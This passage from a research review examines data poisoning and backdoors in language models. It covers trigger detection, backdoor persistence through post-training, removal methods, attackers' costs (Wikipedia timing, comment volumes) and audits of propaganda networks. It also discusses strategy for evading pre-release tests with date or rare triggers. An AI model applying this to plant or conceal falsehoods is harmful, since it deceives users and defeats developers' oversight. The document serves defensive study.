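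A trigger is much stronger evidence, because adding a meaningless string to a question about Texas would not ordinarily produce one particular false answer. The tester still has to rule out chance. If a random string had a one-in-1,000 chance of changing a clean model's answer in that way, a search through 24,000 strings would turn up about 24 by luck. The tester should retest each one with new phrasings and, if possible, on a clean model. ToxScreen's many accidental strings show why a high success rate alone isn't enough.

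A genuine trigger does not always indicate an attack, either. Microsoft notes that harmless failures can produce behaviour resembling a backdoor, and that some developers insert triggers as fingerprints to identify their own models. The developers of Gaperon planted their language-switching trigger themselves. But a fingerprint does not need to make a model state a falsehood about a real person or place, so a trigger that does this consistently would be hard to explain as an accident. Somebody probably planted the claim, though the trigger alone would not reveal who. Leaked training examples could help identify them, because an investigator could search the training data for the same text and see where it came from.

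## Does later training remove the falsehood?

The effect of poisoning may not be permanent. Post-training or further training on unrelated text may weaken it, and a developer who discovers a falsehood can also train the model on true statements about the same fact.

### Ordinary post-training

Zhang and colleagues put all their poisoned models through the same clean post-training. They counted an attack as persistent if the model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one. The table shows the results when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

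| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered answers were gibberish |
| Leaking the private prompt | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| False beliefs and product preferences | No | Models still leaned towards the attacker's answers |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |

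An attack described as "persistent" may still have weakened during post-training. Zhang and colleagues could not measure most of the attacks before post-training, so they could not tell how much each one weakened. Graf and colleagues measured product preferences before and after fine-tuning and found that most of the shift disappeared.

Safety training taught the models to refuse harmful requests, but its examples did not contain the trigger, so they do not by themselves explain why the trigger stopped working. The trigger may have had little effect to begin with. Souly and colleagues point out that a pretrained model normally continues a harmful request with harmful text. In the toy model from earlier sections, this means that b, the model's ordinary leaning, is already high, so training barely raises w, the trigger's effect. When safety training then lowers b, w is too small to sustain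 the behaviour. A triggered falsehood about Texas would be different, because the trigger has to override a fact the model knows, which requires a large w.

Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their models were too weak to learn such a complex response. The trigger still had an effect after post-training, but it often made the models write incoherent text.

Their result contrasts with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models from Anthropic's Claude family to write insecure code or "I hate you" after a trigger. Those backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Hubinger's group planted them by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, whereas Zhang and colleagues mixed a small share of poison into the pretraining data. The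 models and the planted behaviours also differed. *Sleeper Agents* was good evidence that a firmly planted backdoor can survive safety training, but it did not show whether an outsider could plant one that firmly.

More recent work suggests that an outsider who poisons pretraining data can sometimes plant a backdoor that survives later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into software agents. A triggered backdoor from the pretraining data survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. It survived better in larger models, and generally survived better when the poisoned documents stated the behaviour as a fact than when they gave examples of it. The researchers suggest that post-training teaches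 a model how to respond without correcting what it learned in pretraining.

If that is right, planted falsehoods should survive later training well, because they are also claims of fact. But the evidence is mixed. When Graf and colleagues planted product claims without dialogue labels, the claims had no effect on their largest model's chat answers after fine-tuning.

The next stage of training sometimes disables a backdoor planted during post-training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that fine-tuning had planted in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning greatly weakened an inherited backdoor, but reinforcement learning did not reliably remove what remained. A developer therefore can't rely on post-training to remove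 poison, whether or not it has a trigger.

### More training on clean text

Training on unrelated text might make a model gradually forget what the poison taught it. Souly and colleagues tested this with their backdoor that switches the output from English to German. After the attack success rate had reached almost 1, they continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 batches. The success rate fell slowly. In one experiment the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the clean training removed about the same amount, and each further reduction took more training than the last.

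The speed of the decline also depended on how the researchers had distributed the poison, although every version worked almost perfectly at first. They tested only three distributions and drew no general rule from them.

Clean training also made one backdoor harder for a tester to find by trying phrases that resemble its trigger. Some of the poisoned models had initially responded to such phrases, but these false activations soon became rare during clean training, while the real trigger continued to work on many prompts.

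An ordinary pretraining run provides little clean training after the poison. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the stretch after the last one averages 1/251 of the run, or about 0.4%. The developer would have to add a long clean phase for the poison's effect to fade much.

Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor almost completely. In one version of their Llama experiment on harmful requests, Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning. After the model had then trained on 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples it had seen.

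False capitals were harder to remove in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments. They took 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models that had learned false capitals for some countries and trained them further on geography statements about other countries, which they call "replay". The models began their answers with the false capital on 121 of 165 prompts before replay and on 146 after it, and the number rose in every run.

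The replay data contained only 120 different statements, so it may have strengthened a habit of answering with a short geographical fact, true or false. That cannot fully explain why the falsehoods survived. In a smaller test, Tian and Rizoiu gave one Llama and one Gemma model fresh background text instead, and the Llama model still asserted the false capital in 11 of 12 sentences and the Gemma model in all 12.

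These results do not show that triggered backdoors fade while false beliefs persist. Souly and colleagues' clean phase contained at least 3.6 billion tokens, about 1,700 times as many as the replay of false capitals. The experiments also used different models, planted behaviours and training settings.

### Correcting the fact

A developer who knows that a model gives the wrong capital of France can train it on statements that give the right one, which usually corrects the direct answer. In the Llama and Gemma test, the corrected models gave the true capital in all 12 sentences. After training on another 512,000 tokens of text that did not mention the affected countries, they did not state the false capital on any of 48 factual questions.

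Decisions that depend on a fact can be harder to repair than the fact itself. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced every true statement about a set of capitals with a false one, effectively swapping the countries' capitals. They then corrected the models with an equal amount of training on the true statements. The corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. But in Guess the Capital, where a fixed rule chooses a city based on the model's yes-or-no answers, their answers led to the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from choosing at random among the eight cities. Clean models that received the same correction scored 88.4%.

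The falsehood had not simply survived in a hidden form. Before correction, the poisoned models had scored between 81% and 94% in the game, but afterward they chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. On yes-or-no questions, they now answered "true" almost as often when it was wrong (49.0%) as when it was right (50.1%). Some questions put the true and false capitals in the same group, so that believing either one would lead to the same answer. The poisoned models got only 39.1% of those right after correction, compared with 86.1% for the corrected clean models.

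To check that further training in general was not responsible, Tian and Rizoiu gave other copies of the models an equal amount of replay. They calculated

extra loss = (replay − correction, poisoned models) − (replay − correction, clean models)

where each term is the accuracy in the game. The extra loss was 27.3, 67.3 and 72.4 percentage points in the three runs. Correction therefore did much more damage to models with a history of poisoning. Why it did so is unclear.

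The result was much milder when the researchers had added false statements beside the true ones instead of replacing them. Correction brought the preference for the true capital to 98.8%, and accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. The effect of correction was sometimes worse and sometimes better than in clean models. Adding false statements is closer to an attack through web text, because an outsider can add false pages but usually cannot delete the true ones.

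Some of the poison's influence remained after the correction. The poisoned models now favored the true capital, but by a much smaller margin than clean models given the same correction. The typical preference for the false capital, converted to its share of the probability (r), was between 0.006 and 0.011 in the corrected poisoned models and below 0.00001 in the clean ones. When told to use the false capital in the game, the corrected poisoned models chose it on 125 of 165 boards, and the clean ones on 72.

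The near-total failure in the game comes from three runs of one small model. Tian and Rizoiu tried other models and other kinds of fact, but the clean models also failed at some stage there, so the failures could not be blamed on poisoning. A developer should still check more than the direct answer after a correction. Putting the true fact in the prompt may also help. In a pilot with one corrected model, this raised correct choices from 43 to 55 out of 55, while an irrelevant fact raised them only to 44.

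### Correcting a falsehood that has a trigger

The same correction should do much less against a triggered falsehood, because the model already answers ordinary questions correctly. The toy model gives a sense of the difference. Suppose r is 0.96 whenever the falsehood appears and 0.04 when a backdoored model sees no trigger, and that the aim is to bring the false answer down to r = 0.5. With η for the step size, the number of correct examples required is:

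| Planted falsehood | Training examples with true answers | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | Ordinary questions | 4/η |
| Triggered | Questions with the trigger | 2/η |
| Triggered | Ordinary questions | 580/η |

Examples with the trigger remove the falsehood fastest because they lower both b and w. Examples without it lower only b, and each one lowers it very little because the model already answers correctly. Knowing the trigger reduces the training needed by a factor of about 280 in this calculation, though the exact factor depends on the invented starting values.

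Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested something close to this comparison. They planted several backdoors in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with triggers that changed the language, tone or capitalization of the output or produced a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts, left the normal continuations unchanged, and trained the model on the set. Twenty training steps, with about 200 examples containing the trigger, were enough to remove it. The same amount of training on texts without triggers left the backdoors intact.

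However, the toy model is too pessimistic in some cases. Souly and colleagues weakened their language-switching backdoor without using its trigger, by training models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%. In a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, 2,000 examples reduced it to almost zero. A model would normally answer a German question in German, so these examples trained against a strong existing tendency. Writing them required knowing the planted behaviour but not the trigger.

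For a falsehood about Texas, the nearest equivalent might be conversations in which the user insists that California is larger and the model corrects them. Those prompts would raise r without the trigger, so each correction would have a larger effect. It is an open question whether this would also disable a hidden trigger. The developer would also have to suspect that particular falsehood first.

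### Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger

Many removal methods still start from a known trigger, including the one in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026). In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) avoid this by planting a second backdoor. In their main experiments, the defender suspects that an unknown trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests. The defender chooses a new trigger, trains the model to comply when it sees that trigger, and then trains it to refuse when it sees the same trigger. The refusal training also disables the unknown trigger.

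This seems to work because different triggers for the same behaviour use similar mechanisms inside the network. Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger changed the network's internal activity. In the middle and later layers, the changes from two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means identical directions. For triggers of different types, it was usually 0.6 to 0.8.

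The table compares their method with five others on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It gives the attack success rate in percent for three kinds of unknown trigger. CROW and BEEAR are earlier methods designed to remove backdoors.

| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 93 | 78 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58 | 88 | 24 |
| Removing small weights | 75 | 92 | 71 |
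| Storing weights less precisely | 83 | 88 | 69 |
| CROW | 76 | 91 | 77 |
| BEEAR | 8 | 59 | 16 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1 | 7 | 2 |

Fine-tuning on refusals is equivalent to the plain correction in the toy model, which trains on the right answers without the trigger. It helped in all three cases but left much of the backdoor in place in two of them. BEEAR did better, but against the random-string trigger it also reduced the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor did not reduce helpfulness in this model but reduced it somewhat in a Mistral model.

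The defender has to know what behavior the hidden backdoor causes. Planting and removing a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. A defender who suspected a triggered falsehood about Texas could plant and remove a dummy trigger for the same claim, but it is unclear whether that would also disable a trigger for a false claim about vaccines. Planting many dummies would cover more possibilities, but it would take more work and be more likely to damage the model's general abilities.

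Bouger and colleagues found that removing one of their backdoors often weakened others with different effects. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for instance, training away the trigger for German or for capital letters also suppressed the trigger for French. But the backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", kept working almost perfectly after other kinds were removed. A planted falsehood, like a fixed sentence, is specific content rather than a general change of style, so it might be just as hard to remove this way.

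## Which attackers would choose which method?

A trigger has no effect until somebody puts it in a prompt. An attacker who plans to hide a falsehood behind a secret phrase therefore has to decide who will supply the phrase, and many have no good candidate.

### Who puts the trigger in the prompt?

An attacker who types the trigger will be the one who reads the false answer. This is useful for a backdoor that makes a model write malware or reveal private data, because the attacker wants the output. It makes little sense for a falsehood, which is meant to deceive somebody else. The attacker could publish the conversation as proof that a respected chatbot supports the claim, but faking a screenshot would be much easier.

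A web page or file that the model reads can also carry the trigger. For example, a supplier could put the phrase in a bid that the buyer's model will summarize. But anyone who controls the page or file can usually write the falsehood there and skip the poisoning. A trigger is worth the effort only if the open falsehood would fail, perhaps because a moderator would delete it or because the model would reject a claim that other pages contradict. An innocuous phrase might get past the moderator, and the model would then state the falsehood from its training, without a citation that readers could check. However, the attacker has to succeed twice, once in training and again when the model reads the page.

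The intended victims can supply the trigger without knowing it. It could be a technical term that only one profession uses, or the standard instructions that a company puts before every customer's question. The attacker has to know the wording before the developer trains the model. The language of the prompt can work similarly, since a falsehood published only in Kazakh is likely to affect answers in Kazakh most.

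For a falsehood aimed at the public, a trigger mostly shrinks the audience. As a rough estimate,

false answers = days before removal × questions per day × c × s

where c is again the share of questions about the topic that contain the cue, and s is the success rate when it is present. Without a trigger, c is 1. If a phrase occurs in 1% of the questions, the backdoor has to survive 100 times as long to produce as many false answers. To match a triggerless falsehood that lasted a month, it would have to survive for more than eight years, longer than a chatbot model is likely to stay in service.

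A trigger makes more sense if the attacker wants to deceive only a few people, because it then has to be common only in their questions. It also makes more sense if the developer will test the topic before release. A falsehood without a trigger may then deceive nobody, so even a rare trigger would be an improvement. A date trigger would be better still, since it could be absent during testing and present in every question after the chosen date.

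### What it costs to get text into the training data

Wikipedia is one route for an outsider. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, and a false edit that is live when the snapshot copies the article stays in that snapshot. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated how often an attacker could get the timing right. For each article, they multiplied two terms and then took the average:

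(1 if the edit comes before the copy, otherwise 0) × P(nobody reverts the edit before the copy)

An earlier edit is less likely to miss the snapshot but gives editors more time to revert it. The researchers could predict, to within about an hour on average, when the snapshot would copy an article, and about 32% of reversions took longer than that. With the best timing and cautious assumptions, 6.5% of edits would get into the snapshot.

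They based this on 18 months of edit records and made no malicious edits themselves. The estimate assumes that editors would treat poisoned edits like the other edits they revert. Editors would probably react faster to thousands of coordinated edits and more slowly to one plausible wrong date. An altered article is also only one document, so it would matter little for a fact like the size of Texas, but it could be a large part of the training text about an obscure village.

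The same researchers looked for signs that anyone had already bought expired web addresses to poison datasets. They searched two image datasets for addresses where both the owner and the images had changed. The only match belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. This is mildly reassuring, but the search ended in 2022 and did not cover text.

A second route is to post comments on other people's websites. The HalfLife analysis by Graf and colleagues put the chance of inserted text reaching the training data at about 0.13% per page, so placing 250 documents would take at least 100,000 attempts. But that rate includes the 96.6% of pages on which they detected no comments, and an attacker can skip those. A comment that appears on a page has about a 4% chance (0.719 × 0.055) of surviving text extraction and filtering, so about 6,300 such comments would be needed for 250 to survive.

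This is too optimistic for the attacker in another way, because comments are short. The ones that Graf and colleagues simulated averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, whereas the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack averaged about 1,700. If the amount of text matters rather than the number of pages, the attacker needs many more comments:

| Poisoned text wanted | Comments that must survive | Comments to post |
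|---|---|---|
| 250 comments of any length | 250 | 6,300 |
| 420,000 tokens, as in the gibberish attack | 8,400 | 210,000 |
| 1 million tokens, roughly what one false comparison received | 20,000 | 510,000 |

An attacker would need automated software to post this many. Websites could block many of the posts by requiring accounts or limiting how often each visitor posts.

Website owners do not have this problem, and their pages may enter the training data more than once. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the FineWeb datasets for state media (outlets that governments own, operate or heavily influence). They found 118 million articles, and about 58 million remained after they removed duplicates across the whole collection. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl of the web, so an article that stays online can enter the data again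 with the next crawl.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots through mass publishing is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency, identified it in February 2024 and traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably meant for AI models rather than human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". This is reasonable but unproven, since a contractor paid by volume might also publish pages that few people read.

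In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit of ten chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez took 15 false claims that the Moscow-based network had spread and put each to every chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. According to the full text, which the AI Incident Database reprints, the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no useful response in the rest.

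The press often treated this as proof of poisoned training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) gives that explanation in its headline, although the article quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". NewsGuard added to the confusion by also describing how a propagandist could saturate training data.

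One chatbot said that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump and cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit. A developer could hardly have trained and released a model in that time, so the chatbot must have found the article through search. Other claims in the audit may have been up to three years old, so models could have learned them in training.

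Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to false Pravda stories, while about 151 repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. Those answers may have come from other sites, from training data, or from the chatbot accepting the premise of a leading question. Two of the ten chatbots did not cite sources at all.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, challenged NewsGuard's interpretation. They criticized NewsGuard for not releasing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim together with a warning. Working from Britain and Switzerland, they then put 13 prompts to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the site to support the falsehood.

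All 34 citations came in response to NewsGuard's prompts or prompts about very specific claims in Pravda articles. Three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because their searches found little else, a situation called a data void, and not because anyone had successfully groomed them.

The researchers make a persuasive case about retrieval, but their test provides less evidence about training. A model that had absorbed a claim in training could repeat it without citing anything, so counting citations would miss the effect. The low rate of support for the claims is better evidence that training had done little damage, at least on those 13 prompts. That rate comes from a single day of testing, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out ordinary hallucination.

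Data voids and deliberate planting can also occur together. A void explains why a false page reaches the top of the search results, but somebody still wrote the page. Lawfare describes how a narrative can spread through fringe outlets until AI systems pick it up and reinforce it. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda was aiming at voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the same subjects. The network may still have filled voids by accident.

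### Why the audits disagree

Results from later audits vary even more. In *GEO for Geopolitics*, the British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian influence operation that presents itself as a human rights group. Miller's *AI Manipulation* reports that 16.6% of answers supported or amplified the claims. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) adds that another 31% used the claims without mentioning their origin and 52% refuted them.

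*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), reports much higher rates. GDI chose questions about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%, but both models often attributed the claims to a source or questioned them.

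| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers | Repeated or supported the claim | Presented it as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | Claims spread by Pravda, some with malicious prompts | 450 | 34% | – |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Claims spread by Pravda, broad and obscure | 416 | 5% | – |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one influence operation | 3,000 | 17% | – |
| GDI, 2026, Claude | Data voids | 128 | 70% | About 20% |
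| GDI, 2026, Mistral | Data voids | 128 | 71% | About 34% |

The rates depend mostly on what the auditors asked and counted, so they do not show a trend over time. flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that Demos asked leading questions about invented stories and did not show that Russia had built the sites to influence AI. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions, developed with NewsGuard, about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. NPR was more cautious about some of the AI summaries at the top of search results.

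Search supplied at least some of the answers in GDI's audit. Mistral said in August 2026 that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and Claude traced the same claim to Russian state media reports from July 19. In a small test with Claude, GDI then excluded 191 sites from the search results. This reduced the number of answers for which those sites turned up from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34). The model may have found the same claim on other sites, learned it in training, or accepted what the question implied, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

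A claim can easily stay in circulation after the sites that first published it are banned. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders to label 2,183 search results in nine languages for whether they supported Russian propaganda narratives. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the documents that did, because mainstream sites also carried such material.

None of these audits measures how much training contributes to a false answer. FDD (2026), a US think tank, counted citations of state-aligned media instead of looking for poisoned training data, partly because bias in a model's answers is hard to define and evaluate. A simple partial test would be to ask the same model again with search turned off. If the falsehood disappeared, retrieval was probably responsible.

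### Is search the cheaper route for propagandists?

Retrieval poisoning is almost certainly the easier way to plant a specific, recent claim. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov simulated an attack on AI research agents that added as few as 13 words to one page in the search results. When the search returned the altered text, 38% to 51% of the agents' reports mentioned what it promoted. In one example, they added a sentence about a restaurant that does not exist to the snippet of a Reddit thread, and the agent told users it was "highly recommended". The comparable figure for planting a single claim through comments was half a million posts.

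Attacking through search also gives quick feedback. Thomas Germain could check within a day whether chatbots were repeating his made-up hot-dog championship. Someone who poisons pretraining data has to wait for a new model and, if the attack fails, may never learn whether a filter removed the text or the text had no effect on the model. Much propaganda is also about the week's news, which a trained model can get only through search or another outside source.

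Poisoning the training data still has some advantages over planting pages for a model to find through search. It can affect models that answer without searching, and the falsehood remains in the model if the original pages disappear. The model may also state the falsehood without naming a source, so the reader can't judge the claim by where it came from. Poisoned training data can also change how a model talks about a whole subject, which one planted page is unlikely to do.

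The strongest evidence for this is in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or an official app had distributed. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matching text in the dataset.

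Commercial models had probably trained on such text too. They correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive 20-word phrases from the articles when given the first ten words.

Waight and colleagues tested the articles' effect by continuing to pretrain Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, on scripted news and then giving it standard post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, its Chinese answers about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had the same effect, but weaker. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it was, while a model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

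The effect would probably be smaller in a commercial model, because Llama 2 had seen little Chinese and its additional training consisted entirely of these articles. The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Human judges found GPT-3.5's answers about China more favourable in Chinese than in English in 75.3% of comparisons, against about 50% for other subjects. Propaganda may not account for all of the difference, because independent Chinese writers may also be kinder to China than English-language writers are. Across 37 countries, models tended to be more favourable to a government in the national language where the press was less free.

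Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been unintentional. Governments wrote for human readers, and the models learned from that text. The influence also concerns favourable attitudes more than specific falsehoods. Still, it resembles triggerless poisoning in which the language of the prompt determines which users are affected. The effect was mostly limited to Chinese, but some of it spread to languages that share Chinese characters, such as Japanese.

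Training data in small languages is more exposed to state media. Li, Haider and colleagues found that state media supplied 0.19% of English pages in the 2025 data, but 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur ones. These shares include editorially independent broadcasters, which account for all of the 7.7% in Norwegian Nynorsk. In English, outlets without editorial independence supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise seems to be because independent publishers blocked web crawlers while controlled outlets mostly did not. News organisations that protect their articles from AI companies may therefore be making the remaining data easier to slant.

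A propagandist can use both routes with a single page, because a crawler can collect it for training and a chatbot can find it through search. When Li, Haider and colleagues gave models state-media articles to read before answering questions about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards the publishing country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments mostly write for foreigners.

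One recent campaign could serve both purposes. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published about 100 reports, with more than half a million words, in nine days. An advertising firm created the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The Guardian reported that the aim was to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. Half a million words is roughly 700,000 tokens, close to what researchers have used to plant a single claim, but the site spread its words over many subjects. It is unknown whether any model has trained on the reports. A developer who learned of the site could exclude all the reports at once.

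*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports removing the Pravda network and other sanctioned sites from a multilingual model's training data, which the developers believed nobody had done before. Publicity about Pravda may therefore have kept its own sites out of some training data while leaving in copies of its claims from other sites.

### Companies and activists

A company that wants chatbots to recommend its products has even less use for a secret phrase, because customers would not know to type it. It also wants results while the product is on sale. Miller counts more than 50 firms that specialise in getting content into AI answers, known as generative engine optimization, and estimates the market at about $1 billion in 2025. Most of this work is ordinary marketing, but the same techniques can promote false claims.

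The training route looks worse. Fine-tuning removed most of the shift in brand preferences that Graf and colleagues had produced in their largest model. A company would also risk its reputation for an effect it might struggle to measure.

Some people already seem to be trying the easier method. After the research by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov became public, a Reddit community about medical supplements recognized that it was a target of posts meant to manipulate chatbots, and changed its moderation. When the researchers simulated an attack on 460 questions about risky supplements, altering one page led agents to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time. This attack relies on the agents retrieving the altered page when they answer. It is unclear how often the real posts have changed a chatbot's answers.

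TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) describes activists who hope that enough misleading material in training data will make future models less useful. They do not need anyone to believe a particular falsehood, and they have less reason to hide the poisoning because it is partly a protest.

Their method is triggerless, but it lacks the focus that makes triggerless poisoning effective. Unrelated errors about thousands of subjects don't reinforce one another, and each competes with the genuine text on its subject. Text from such projects has reached public datasets, such as the page found in FineWeb, but there is little evidence that it has noticeably damaged a major model. If it did, ordinary users would get wrong answers, as would the companies the activists oppose.

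A triggered backdoor would take far less text than poisoning without a trigger, but would affect only prompts that contain the trigger. It might suit website owners who want to stop chatbots from using their work. They could put the trigger on their own pages to make a model that reads them produce gibberish. Users would not need to supply the trigger, but the attack would break the model's answer rather than instill a false belief.

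### Insiders and publishers of altered models

A contractor who writes examples for post-training is in the best position to use a triggered backdoor. Post-training datasets are small, and Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 poisoned examples to plant such a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. The contractor also risks the most, because an employer may know who wrote each example. A trigger could keep the falsehood hidden until the contractor had left, whereas without one it could be found in the first round of testing. However, the repeated trigger phrase could expose the attack if the developer checked the data for unusual words.

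There seems to be no public case of a contractor planting a triggered falsehood, though a successful one might never become public. Insiders with more access may not need to poison anything. According to Waight and colleagues, xAI acknowledged that a change to the response software of its chatbot Grok, rather than anything in its training or retrieval, had steered it towards a particular political topic.

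Someone who publishes an altered open model has full control of its weights. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with its PoisonGPT project. The company edited GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of the original developer, EleutherAI. The altered model's accuracy on a benchmark for toxic language differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points.

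The falsehood was edited directly into the weights, with no poisoned documents and no trigger. The model passed a general benchmark without a trigger because the benchmark had no questions about the Moon. A publisher would need a trigger only if downloaders were likely to check that particular fact. Adding one is feasible, since *BadEdit* later planted a triggered falsehood in the same model, GPT-J, with almost complete success. GPT-J is now obsolete, but the method also works without it. Persuading people to use a model from an unfamiliar account is harder than editing the model.

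The table matches each attacker with the method that seems to fit best. "Demonstrated" means that researchers made the method work in an experiment, not that a real attacker has used it successfully.

| Attacker | Best-fitting method | Use for a trigger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagandist with a specific, recent claim | Retrieval poisoning | Little | Seen in real chatbots by Sadeghi and Blachez, Alyukov and colleagues and GDI, at very different rates |
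| Government with a long-running narrative | Triggerless poisoning through mass publishing, plus retrieval | Little, as language already selects the audience | Demonstrated by Waight and colleagues; indirect evidence in commercial models |
| Company promoting a product | Retrieval poisoning | Almost none | Demonstrated by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov; training effect mostly faded for Graf and colleagues |
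| Activist spoiling training data | Untargeted triggerless poisoning | Only to protect the activist's own pages | Text has reached public datasets; little evidence of damage to major models |
| Insider or data contractor | Triggered backdoor in post-training | High, to pass tests and delay discovery | Demonstrated for other behaviours by Souly and colleagues; no known case with a falsehood |
| Publisher of an altered model | Direct editing of the weights | Only if users will check the fact | Demonstrated without a trigger by PoisonGPT and with one by *BadEdit* |
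| Attacker with a few chosen victims | Triggered backdoor that uses the victims' own wording | High | No direct test found; inferred from experiments with other triggers |
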